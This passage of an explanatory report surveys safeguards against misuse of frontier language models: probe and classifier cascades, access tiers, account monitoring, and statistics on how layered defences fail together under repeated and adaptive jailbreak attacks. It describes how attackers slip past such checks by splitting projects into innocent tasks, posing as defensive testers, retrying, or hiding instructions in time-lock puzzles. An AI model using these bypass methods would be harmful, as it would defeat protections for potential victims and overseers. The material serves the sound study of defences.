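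The main difficulty was the length of requests. Gemini accepts requests of about a million tokens, enough for several complete software projects, and a harmful instruction might take up one sentence. If a simple probe averages its score over the whole request, that sentence has almost no effect on the result. A probe that uses the highest score anywhere in the request can flag long harmless requests by mistake, because more text gives it more chances to be wrong. One such probe flagged 82% of them.

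Kramár and colleagues settled on a compromise, in which the probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest of those averages. These are its error rates beside those of the simple probe and of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they instructed to act as a classifier:

| Type of request | Simple averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary programming, wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
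| Harmless security questions, wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks, missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long requests, missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns, missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that another model had disguised, missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe performed nearly as well as Flash overall, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It did much worse than Flash on disguised and multi-turn attacks, where a detector has to work out what is actually being requested. Kramár and colleagues said their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

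The thresholds behind these figures depend on how false alarms are weighed against missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare and they wanted to almost never block ordinary users. A developer with other priorities could set the same probe to miss fewer attacks, but it would then interrupt more programmers.

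Google also tested a cascade in which the probe alone allows requests with low scores and blocks those with high ones. Gemini Flash classifies the uncertain cases in between, about 8% of the total. The cascade made fewer errors than either detector alone, although the margins of uncertainty overlapped. In Anthropic's cascade, the probe can allow an exchange by itself but cannot block one. Google's version calls the more compute-intensive classifier less often, but any confident mistake by the probe is final.

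The two companies' results don't show whose screen is better, because Google counted errors on individual requests about hacking, while Anthropic counted how often people found a technique that worked on most questions in a set about weapons.

### The classifiers on Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 uses Anthropic's cascade of probe and classifier for cybersecurity. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long agentic tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps, because the company considers these the main route to widespread abuse. Anthropic reported that in a test that gave the model up to 300 turns to build an attack on a web browser's code, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but on average only after 27 turns.

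The four categories of cybersecurity use, which decided how Fable 5 treated the administrator's question, are the targets for this training. Anthropic sorts requests mainly by how much they help attackers compared with defenders:

| Category | Reason for the category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Helps attackers far more than defenders | Sabotaging power or water systems, spreading malware | Block |
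| High-risk dual use | Routine for professionals, but designed to imitate an attack | Penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Mostly defensive | Mapping public systems, testing encryption protocols | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Little or no chance of abuse | Debugging, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

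Two of these boundaries depend on facts outside the request. Searching for a flaw is high-risk if only Fable 5 could find it and low-risk if other models can, so the same request may become acceptable when a competitor releases a better model. The classifier also must classify the request before anyone knows how hard the flaw will be to find. The system owner's permission separates a penetration test from a break-in, and a classifier cannot verify that permission from text. Anthropic says it expects to block high-risk uses on Fable 5 until it can better limit them to people it knows are legitimate.

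The safety margin takes up much of the low-risk category. It catches harmful requests that the classifier underrates, and it keeps weak jailbreaks from getting seriously harmful requests through. Suppose the classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, seriously harmful ones score above 0.6, and Anthropic blocks everything above 0.3. A disguise that lowers scores by 0.2 would get a borderline request through by taking it from 0.45 to 0.25, but a harmful request at 0.7 would fall only to 0.5 and remain blocked. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 were this weak. It still added a classifier to block a technique that Amazon researchers had reported, which increased the number of harmless programming requests flagged.

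A wide margin would be hard to justify if every block were a refusal. With the fallback to Claude Opus 4.8, a user who is blocked by mistake still gets an answer from a capable model. Besides cybersecurity, the fallback at launch covered most questions on biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy Fable's abilities into another model. Within days, Anthropic extended it to some work on building advanced AI systems, which it had first handled with a different safeguard. Opus 5 has since replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback model for biology.

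Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) says that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic's own tests show that Opus 4.8 is weaker, but by how much depends on the task. With safeguards off for both models, Mythos 5 (the same model as Fable 5) turned known browser crashes into working attacks in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. On a simpler test of reproducing known software flaws, the scores were 83.8% and 78.1%. The fallback therefore removes most of Fable's advantage at the hardest tasks, but leaves an attacker with a model that is nearly as good at some easier ones. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, but they are weaker. An automated attacker completed 5% of a set of mostly simple hacking tasks on Fable 5 and 57% on Opus 4.8.

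When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic said that a reward programme had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing. Nearly all of that effort went into a public competition against Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, where about 100,000 attempts led to two jailbreaks, each for a single simple task. Fable 5 itself received about 2,000 submissions, none successful. Participants also lacked the access they would have needed to automate their attacks.

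The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacked Fable 5's final safeguards with manual and automated methods and got further. Within hours it found a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes got the model through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a complete one. The institute was still working on it when Fable 5 went on sale.

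### Why most alarms are false

When harmful requests are rare, most blocks are mistaken, even if the classifier is far more accurate than the screen with a 1% error rate in the earlier example. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier detects 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. Each day it would flag 95 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones. The traffic figures are invented, and the two rates resemble published ones that come from different systems.

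The classifier catches 95 harmful exchanges and misses 5. It also flags 0.05% of the other 9,999,900, which is about 5,000. The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%

If the classifier caught all 100 harmful exchanges, the share of alarms that are real would rise only to 2.0%. Halving the false-positive rate would almost double the current share, to 3.7%. For half of all alarms to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless exchange in 105,000, roughly fifty times fewer than it does now. Google's selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary programming requests. That rate would produce about 70,000 false alarms a day, so a probe of that kind works better as a first stage than as the only check.

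These numbers may be acceptable for automatic blocking. The service stops 95 of 100 harmful exchanges without anyone reading them and interrupts one harmless exchange in 2,000. With a fallback, the interrupted user loses only some quality. However, false alarms affect some users more than others because they cluster around the subjects that the classifier watches, such as chemistry and security.

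Human review of every alarm is much harder to justify. If each review takes five minutes, 5,095 alarms take about 425 hours, or a full working day for 53 people. Only about one alarm in 54 would be a real case, and reviewers might well stop expecting to find any. The company would also be reading about 5,000 private conversations a day in which nobody had done anything wrong. It can reduce the load by having people read only the most serious alarms, or by first running a slower, more accurate classifier over all of them. The second classifier helps only if it does not repeat the first one's mistakes.

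An alarm is also poor grounds for punishing a user. If each alarm came from a different user and the company banned them all, about 98% of the bans would be mistakes.

Several alarms from one account are better evidence of an attack than a single alarm. If each attempt is independent, an attacker whom the classifier stops 95% of the time has a better-than-even chance of getting through within 14 attempts, but will usually set off several alarms first. For a randomly chosen harmless user, the chance of even two false alarms in a row is one in 4 million. Repeated false alarms are more likely for the server administrator, who asks about software flaws all day, because whatever made the classifier flag her first question will probably make it flag the next one too.

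## Account monitoring, identity checks and restricted access

Repeated alarms give a developer a reason to look at an account, but they don't show whether its owner administers servers or breaks into them. To decide that, the developer needs to know what else the account has been doing, and sometimes who is using it. Offline monitoring, the review of stored traffic after the model has answered, covers the account's activity, while identity checks and restricted access address who is using it.

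### Patterns that no single message shows

Screening can detect little when a user splits a harmful project into innocent-looking tasks, because most of the tasks could also be part of a legitimate project. Biology has many such tasks. Anthropic points out that laboratories must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. It also warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

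The log of a whole account can reveal more, since few people need every part of the same harmful project. Suppose a service has a million accounts, and ten belong to attackers whose project requires five kinds of request. If 5% of harmless accounts make each kind of request, independently of the others, the share that make all five is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. A search for accounts that made all five would find the ten attackers and probably nobody else.

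In practice, the five kinds of request are likely to be related. If 2,000 of the accounts belong to professional security testers whose work involves all five, the same search finds 2,010 accounts, and only one in 201 belongs to an attacker. A more sophisticated search may not help much, because the testers and the attackers do the same things. A long log is hardly better than a single request for determining whether a system's owner gave permission.

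### Reviewing logs and closing accounts

A company can use slower and more accurate methods in a later review than in real-time screening, because no user is waiting for an answer. Software can summarise conversations, group similar ones and compare an account's recent use with its history. Staff can then read the cases that look most serious.

Reviewers also look for accounts run by the same person or group. An attacker can spread a project over several accounts so that none of them shows the whole pattern, or open a new account after a ban. Shared payment details, a shared network address or very similar requests may connect these accounts, but each can also link unrelated ones. Everyone at a university may use the same network address, so banning every linked account could punish people with no connection to the attacker.

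The problem is largest in distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that distillers often use thousands of fake accounts. Closing these accounts one at a time would be slow, so Anthropic also stopped developers who open new accounts from using a function that distillers had exploited to extract Claude's reasoning.

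Users who repeatedly try to defeat the safeguards can be banned even if they never succeed. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said in 2025 that the company "offboards" users who consistently try to jailbreak Claude, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Safety researchers also make such attempts as a normal part of their work. Anthropic has since opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5.

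A user banned by one company can go to another, so alerting the victims, other companies or the police may do more than a ban. In its August 2025 post about safeguards in long conversations, OpenAI said that a small team reviews conversations in which users appear to be planning to harm others. The team can ban the user, and OpenAI may tell the police if it finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm. At that time, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

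Developers also publish reports on some of the misuse they find. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. It divided the attacks into small tasks that looked innocent out of context, and told Claude that it worked for a security firm doing defensive tests.

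Anthropic spent the next ten days tracing the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Some of the break-ins succeeded before Anthropic detected the group. Outsiders can't tell how long the group went unnoticed, because the published report includes the date of detection but not the date the campaign began.

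In an earlier case, described in Anthropic's August 2025 threat intelligence report, a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health and emergency services, and threatened to publish it unless they paid. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a classifier to detect similar activity and shared technical details with the authorities. In both cases, monitoring came too late to protect the first victims but probably protected later ones. A company can report only the misuse it detects, so its reports can't show what share of all misuse that is.

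### Looser safeguards for vetted users

Under tiered access, a developer gives users it has vetted more freedom than it gives the public. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, it limited Mythos 5 to selected biology researchers and participants in Project Glasswing, as HLTH (2026) reported. Glasswing is a programme for organisations that use Anthropic's strongest models for defensive security work, and Anthropic had already extended it to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Mythos 5.1, however, was at first available only to some US organisations, while Anthropic coordinated with the US government on admitting others. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the latest version is open to vetted organisations through two programmes.

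The Cyber Verification Program gives security teams reduced cybersecurity safeguards on several models, including Mythos 5.2 and the less capable Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives biologists and drug developers a set of safeguards designed for professional research and leaves all other safeguards in place. Anthropic developed this program and enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government.

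OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. In April it began expanding the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. It also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model trained to refuse less security work. The model can analyse compiled software without the source code, which helps defenders check whether a program is malicious. Fable 5.1, by contrast, passes the request to an Opus model when a user asks it to scan compiled software for vulnerabilities.

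The two companies therefore loosen different layers. Anthropic relaxes the safeguards around an unchanged model, whereas OpenAI changed the refusals inside the model.

OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards", and OpenAI applies this by offering several levels of access. Customers already in OpenAI's cybersecurity programme can ask for a higher level if they provide more evidence that they are defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals apply through ChatGPT and companies through OpenAI's sales staff, according to TestingCatalog, and the most permissive level went first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

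OpenAI limits its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. Applicants need a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Before granting access, OpenAI also considers the institution's biosafety and security controls, among other things.

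| Programme | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Security teams | Reduced cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals | Biology safeguards that permit professional research | Anthropic, with US government involvement |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | Individual defenders and companies | Fewer refusals of security work, with more freedom at higher levels | OpenAI |
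| OpenAI, Life Science Research Special Access Program | Select institutions with service agreements | A less restricted version of OpenAI's services | OpenAI |

How much a user gains from vetted access depends on their work. On a test of scientific research tasks, the public model, Fable 5.2, scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. The safeguards made little difference on that test, but they matter much more to people who design proteins or test networks for a living, because Fable passes much of that work to a weaker model.

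Even for these users, access to the strongest model may matter less than looser safeguards. On a test of rediscovering known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 81.3%. On a protein-design test, they scored 85.1% and 82.6%. A security team that obtained only Opus 5.5 through the programme would probably lose some ability but keep most of it.

The server administrator could apply to OpenAI as an individual, or to Anthropic with her employer's security team. If accepted, she might get the working exploit she wanted to show her manager. The company would have checked her identity and occupation but not whether she has permission to attack a particular server, so professional testers with excellent references can still break into a system they have no permission to test.

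### Ways past the checks

OpenAI says in *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, the Japanese version of the application form for companies, that it doesn't expect these checks to stop every misuser. It argues that extra identity checks and information about intended use will substantially reduce the risk of harm when combined with the existing safeguards. That is a reasonable standard, but it makes the programme's safety depend on the other safeguards, some of which the programme deliberately loosens.

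An attacker could use forged documents to pass an identity check, but a well-resourced one may not need them. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such a state could put forward real scientists from real institutions, who would pass the check because everything they had written about themselves was true.

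An attacker can also take over an account that somebody else obtained honestly. Vetted accounts are more attractive targets because they have looser safeguards and their past use gives reviewers less reason for suspicion. The developer can still notice a sudden change in location, hours or subject, but only if it keeps monitoring accounts after approving them. It may know very little about who holds ordinary accounts. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality.

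Monitoring requires stored data, but banks, hospitals and law firms often want zero data retention, meaning that the developer keeps no copy of their requests or the model's answers. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its strongest models conflicted with this, and the company has since relaxed it. Eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with zero retention until a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is ready. Members of the Cyber Verification Program who already had zero retention can also keep it for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic has therefore given up much of its ability to review afterwards how these members use a model with reduced cybersecurity safeguards, and relies more on having vetted them properly.

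With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer stores its requests and answers on cloud infrastructure it controls, where automated monitoring checks them. By default, the customer's own staff do any human review. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers and says it offers the same privacy as zero retention while remaining highly effective against misuse. The system should work well when one employee of a large bank misuses the model, since the bank has a strong reason to investigate. It offers less protection if the organisation itself misuses the model, because its own staff would normally do the review. Storing each customer's data separately may also make it harder to connect the parts of a project that someone has spread across several customers.

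Resellers also make it harder to identify and ban misusers. Many people reach a model through another company's product, and that company may appear to the model's developer as a single customer with a lot of varied traffic. The developer can see the requests but not who sent them. Banning the account would cut off every honest user of the product, but leaving it open lets the misuser continue until the reseller finds them. The reseller knows its users better, but it may have no experience of recognising a weapons project and be reluctant to lose paying customers.

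### Privacy, unequal access and Microsoft's proposal

People tell language models things that they would not type into a search engine, and monitoring lets a company's software, and sometimes its staff, read them. Identity checks add a record of who wrote what, which a hacker could steal or a government could demand. A journalist or someone living under a repressive government may have good reasons to stay anonymous. Limits on storage and staff access, such as Anthropic's, reduce the loss of privacy, and so does asking for identification only when a user requests something dangerous. These measures do not fully answer the privacy objection, because users still have to trust the company to follow its own rules.

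Restricted access also favours some researchers over others. Fable 5's launch provoked a backlash from AI researchers over its fallback to an older model on subjects such as biology, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. When Anthropic later offered scientists up to $50,000 in credits per project, any researcher could apply, but those in biology and chemistry could use only Opus models, except for the first few in the access programme. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some legitimate life scientists. A small laboratory without a service agreement, or one outside the United States, has fewer ways to avoid that friction than a large American company.

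The best reply to this objection is that the alternative to restricted access may be no access. Anthropic says that if it had held Fable 5 back until its biology safeguards were more precise, everyone would have waited weeks or months longer. Anthropic can also share some of a model's benefits without sharing the model itself. Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests patches for people to review, now runs on Mythos 5.2. These are good arguments for restricting access, but not for any particular choice of whom to admit. A developer could answer more of the objection by publishing its criteria, deciding quickly and accepting evidence that small or foreign institutions can realistically provide.

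Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes involving governments as well as companies in customer checks. It follows the model of "Know Your Customer" rules in banking, which require a bank to establish who its customers are. Microsoft wants governments to expand such measures at several points in the AI supply chain, because the company that rents out computing power, the developer and the company that builds a product each see different signs of misuse. This could help with resellers, whose users the developer can't identify.

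The checks would be risk-based, focusing on customers who obtain computing power on the scale needed for the most advanced models, or elevated access to high-risk capabilities. People who use a chatbot for everyday tasks would presumably notice no difference. Providers would have to find out who the customer is and who ultimately controls the access, because a shell company might apply on behalf of someone else. They would also have to watch for signs that an intruder has taken over the account, that the customer is evading the rules, or that serious misuse has begun.

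Microsoft also proposes a common international baseline for verification, monitoring, record-keeping and information sharing, so that attackers can't move to the country with the weakest checks. But the comparison with banking also suggests drawbacks. Microsoft, itself a large provider of AI and computing power, can afford compliance staff more easily than a small competitor can. Sharing information could also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly suspects the administrator and passes on her name, she might lose access everywhere, and appealing to a single company would no longer be enough to restore it.

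## Why several layers protect less than their separate failure rates suggest

Developers who rely on defence in depth hope that few attacks will get past every layer. Suppose a harmful request has to pass three layers, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, so that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely, the share of attacks that gets through is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

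or 0.1%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* uses this kind of multiplication to explain why very high safety usually requires several protections. Few people check whether the layers really are independent, however. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) remarks that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

### Failures that coincide

If two layers tend to miss the same attacks, multiplying their miss rates gives too low a figure. The share of attacks that both miss is

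*P* = *p*₁*p*₂ + φ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the layers' separate miss rates and φ is the correlation between their misses. When φ is 0, the second term disappears and multiplication is correct. When φ is 1, the layers miss exactly the same attacks and the second adds nothing.

With two layers that each miss 10% and a φ of 0.5, the result is

*P* = 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055

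so 5.5% of attacks get through instead of 1%. Put another way, the second layer misses 10% of all attacks but 55% of those that the first has already missed.

A low φ isn't always reassuring. If one layer misses 1% of attacks and the other 10%, φ cannot exceed about 0.30, and at that value the weaker layer misses everything that the stronger one misses.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often such failures coincide. The test used 1,119 actions that an AI agent (a model that uses tools) might propose, 560 of which a safeguard should block. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of the action. The others were four language models acting as judges. These are the results for two of the pairs:

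| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The result for the two judges corresponds to a φ of about 0.43. Using judges from different companies gave no clear advantage. Some actions are probably hard for any judge to recognise as dangerous. Yang attributed 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint failures to this, depending on the estimation method. The cause of the rest is unknown.

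The fixed rules did much better as a second layer because they work differently from a judge, but that difference helps only where the rules cover the danger. On a set of tasks in cloud computing and similar areas, which the rules were not written for, they missed 53% of the actions they should have blocked. Yang then added rules for cloud computing, which reduced the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. A developer who looked only at the rule layer's miss rate would have thought the new rules clearly improved the whole system.

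### Seven safeguards on one model

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) argues that people confuse three quantities when they discuss whether safeguards fail together. Behaviour-level co-vulnerability is the extent to which the same harmful requests succeed against two safeguards when the attacker prepares a separate prompt for each safeguard. Prompt-level co-failure is the extent to which two safeguards fail on the same prompt, which is what the formula above describes. The assembled-stack residual is how often an attacker gets past all the safeguards running together. Neither pairwise measure predicts the residual, because safeguards can change what later ones receive, and an attacker can adapt to the whole system.

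Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three on a stack of seven safeguards:

- a guard model that classifies requests and answers
- two probes at different depths of the protected model
- a filter for improbable wording
- a filter for unusual tokens
- a system prompt that encourages refusal
- a method that answers several slightly altered copies of a request and follows the majority.

The main tests protected Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model that is easy to attack, against 100 harmful requests.

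As a control, the same attack was run several times with no safeguards. Requests that succeeded in one run tended to succeed in the next, with an average correlation of 0.620, so this much agreement can occur without safeguards. Only five of the 21 possible pairs of safeguards had a higher correlation, and the largest excess was 0.026. The control itself varied by 0.094 between runs, so an excess that small could easily be chance.

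The safeguards did not fail independently, but the experiment could not attribute their shared failures to particular pairs. Much of the agreement between safeguards arose because some requests are easier than others to get answered. Adjusting for these differences removed 71% of the correlation among pairs without the guard model. A high correlation between two safeguards would therefore be a poor reason to replace one of them.

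The prompt-level results were also misleading because two of the safeguards blocked none of 800 attack prompts. Their failures were perfectly correlated because neither safeguard was doing anything, not because they shared a subtle weakness.

The guard model did most of the work, reducing the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. To see what the other six achieved together, Alotaibi and Ahmed removed it. Attacked separately, each of the six let through between 65% and 75% of the requests. Their combined performance depends heavily on how one calculates it:

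| Method | Share of harmful requests that succeed |
|---|---:|
| Multiplying the six separate rates | about 14% |
| Counting requests that succeeded against all six separately | 47% |
| Attacking the six together | 57% |
| For comparison, the strongest of the six alone | 65% |

Allowing for requests that are easy to get past every safeguard raises the calculated rate from 14% to 47%, which closes most of the gap to 57%. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the remaining 10 points to interactions between the safeguards. Chance may also contribute, because a request had to succeed in six separate attacks to count towards the 47% but in only one to count towards the 57%.

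Interactions between the safeguards clearly increased false positives. With all seven safeguards, the model refused 83% of a set of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, but only 60% were refused with at least one of the safeguards used alone. The other refusals occurred only when safeguards were combined.

These figures come from a 2023 model with seven billion parameters, and Alotaibi and Ahmed do not claim that the results apply to the systems around the strongest models. The method works poorly on systems that resist most attacks. When they repeated the tests on Llama-2, which refuses more readily, too few attacks succeeded to estimate the correlations reliably.

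### Repeated tries

Even a very low joint miss rate offers limited protection if an attacker can keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

At the hopeful rate of 0.1%, an attacker who makes 1,000 tries has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The attacker needs fewer tries when the layers' failures are correlated. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, an attacker needs 69 tries for a better-than-even chance of success. If their failures have a correlation (φ) of 0.5, the attacker needs 13.

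The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success, but some harmful requests are much harder to get answered than others. Suppose half the requests never succeed and the other half succeed on 0.2% of tries. The average is 0.1%, but after 1,000 tries at each, only about 43% of the requests will have succeeded at least once.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a formula that allows for these differences. If *U*(*n*) is the share of harmful requests that have resisted every one of *n* tries, the share that will resist a larger number *N* is approximately

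*U*(*N*) = *U*(*n*) × (*n*/*N*)^α

where α describes how quickly resistance wears down for a particular attack, model and method of grading. If 40% of requests survive 100 tries and α is 0.5, about 13% will survive 1,000. In tests on two models, predictions from 100 tries were wrong by an average of 1.7 percentage points at 1,000 tries. A simpler method, which in effect treated any request that had survived 100 tries as unbreakable, was wrong by 12 points.

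An attacker may not need to reword a refused request. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that a model that refuses a request once may answer it when asked again. Repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed every time when the test just checked for refusal phrases, but only half the time when another model graded the answers.

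*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested a layered defence against repeated attempts. The first design used a classifier as a risk gate and applied the other protections only to requests that the gate flagged. The gate passed 116 of 300 harmful behaviours as safe, and these accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. The later protections could not catch these requests because they were never applied to them. The same applies to any attack that the probe in Anthropic's cascade lets through.

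Bayoumi and colleagues removed the gate and applied two kinds of protection to every request. Instructions around the request told the model to treat the user's text with caution, and the model then reviewed its own answer separately before releasing it. They tested this on two small open-weight models, first with one fixed prompt for each behaviour and then with an automated attacker that had ten tries:

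| Model and defence | One fixed prompt | Up to ten tries |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no added defence | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layered defence | 9.7% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no added defence | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layered defence | 4.0% | 11.7% |

If each try had an independent 9.7% chance of success, ten tries would succeed 64% of the time. The measured rate was 45%, which is consistent with some requests being much harder than others. Most of the increase came from the extra tries rather than from what the attacker learned. In a sample of 100 behaviours on Qwen, an attacker who could read the replies succeeded on 48, compared with 41 for an attacker who couldn't.

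The experiment also shows why the choice of layers matters more than their number. On Qwen, one set of protective instructions let through 20.3% of the fixed prompts, and adding a second set reduced this only to 18.3%. Both sets depend on the model following instructions about how to treat the user's text. The review of the answer, which depends instead on the model detecting its own harmful output, brought the rate down to 9.7%. This difference may explain why the defence held up so much better on Llama.

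### Attackers who adapt

A miss rate or a correlation describes how safeguards performed against one set of attacks, and an attacker can choose others. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the guard model missed 3% of the main attack but 19% of a different one, which had used about a thirtieth as many attempts. Fixed rules have the same problem, because somebody who knows them can write an action that matches none of them, and Yang's test did not include an adaptive attacker.

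*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) adapted its attacks to twelve published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time. McKenzie and colleagues, cited by Alotaibi and Ahmed, also defeated a pipeline of several safeguards. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

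These results undermine the multiplication argument more than a fixed correlation does. Engineers calculating a machine's reliability can usually assume that nobody is trying to make its parts fail together. An adaptive attacker looks for requests that every layer misses, so even an accurate φ from last month's attacks may be too low for next month's.

### Whether a perfect filter is possible

Better engineering might reduce these failures, but two theoretical results suggest that it cannot always eliminate them. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no efficient filter can tell certain harmful requests from innocent ones.

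The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve. One well-known type hides a message behind the value of

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where *r* is a random number, *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers and *t* sets the difficulty. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can calculate the answer by a shortcut. Anyone else is thought to need *t* multiplications, one after another, and cannot save time by using more computers. If a harmful instruction is locked in such a puzzle, a model with enough computing time can open it, but a much faster filter sees only what looks like random data.

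The theorem depends on several assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must exist, which cryptographers consider likely but have not proved. The filter must run much faster than the model and lack full access to the model's internals. There must also be a wide variety of innocent requests to hide the harmful ones among. The theorem proves that a model specially built to find and solve the puzzles can exist, but it does not show that any model on sale is one.

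Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model is contrived, but reply that weaknesses that once seemed artificial have later caused real losses, such as the 2016 theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts. The assumption about speed is realistic for commercial screens, which have to use little compute. However, the theorem describes a filter that cannot access the model's internals, so it does not cover probes, which read them.

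They also proved that even a filter that runs for longer than the model can fail to screen out harmful answers, if it is hard enough to tell from an answer whether it will cause harm. This seems more relevant to answers like a complicated business plan with hidden consequences than to plain instructions for a weapon, which an expert can recognise.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, asked whether a filter could block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if speed did not matter. They proved that, for a model able to produce any finite text, such a filter exists if and only if the rule defining forbidden outputs is decidable, meaning that some program can always determine whether a text breaks it.

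A filter can always determine whether a text contains a phrase from a banned list, but no filter can always determine whether a program would do harm when run. A program might do harm only if a long calculation ends, and no general method can determine in advance, for every calculation, whether it will end. If harmful programs are banned, a filter that blocks all of them must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

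This limit is weaker than it may sound. The infinitely many mistakes could all involve texts that almost nobody will ever write, and Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate. Real models also have a maximum output length, so a perfect filter is possible in principle, although it may be impractical to build. A monitor that sees every action an agent takes, and can stop each one, can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions. Stopping a program when it tries to delete a database is easier than determining from its code whether it ever will.

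Amer and colleagues conclude that a rule about meaning or effects should specify an acceptable error rate and the use and kind of attacker that rate applies to. A promise that a model will never give harmful help would not meet this standard.

### What imperfect layers still achieve

A second layer still helps whenever it blocks anything the first one misses. In the example with a φ of 0.5, it reduces successful attacks from 10% to 5.5%, which is far above the hoped-for 1% but still almost halves them. Bayoumi and colleagues say their defence aims to make attacks take more effort, not to prevent them outright. When the attacker had ten tries, the defence cut successes to about three fifths of the original number on Qwen and a quarter on Llama.

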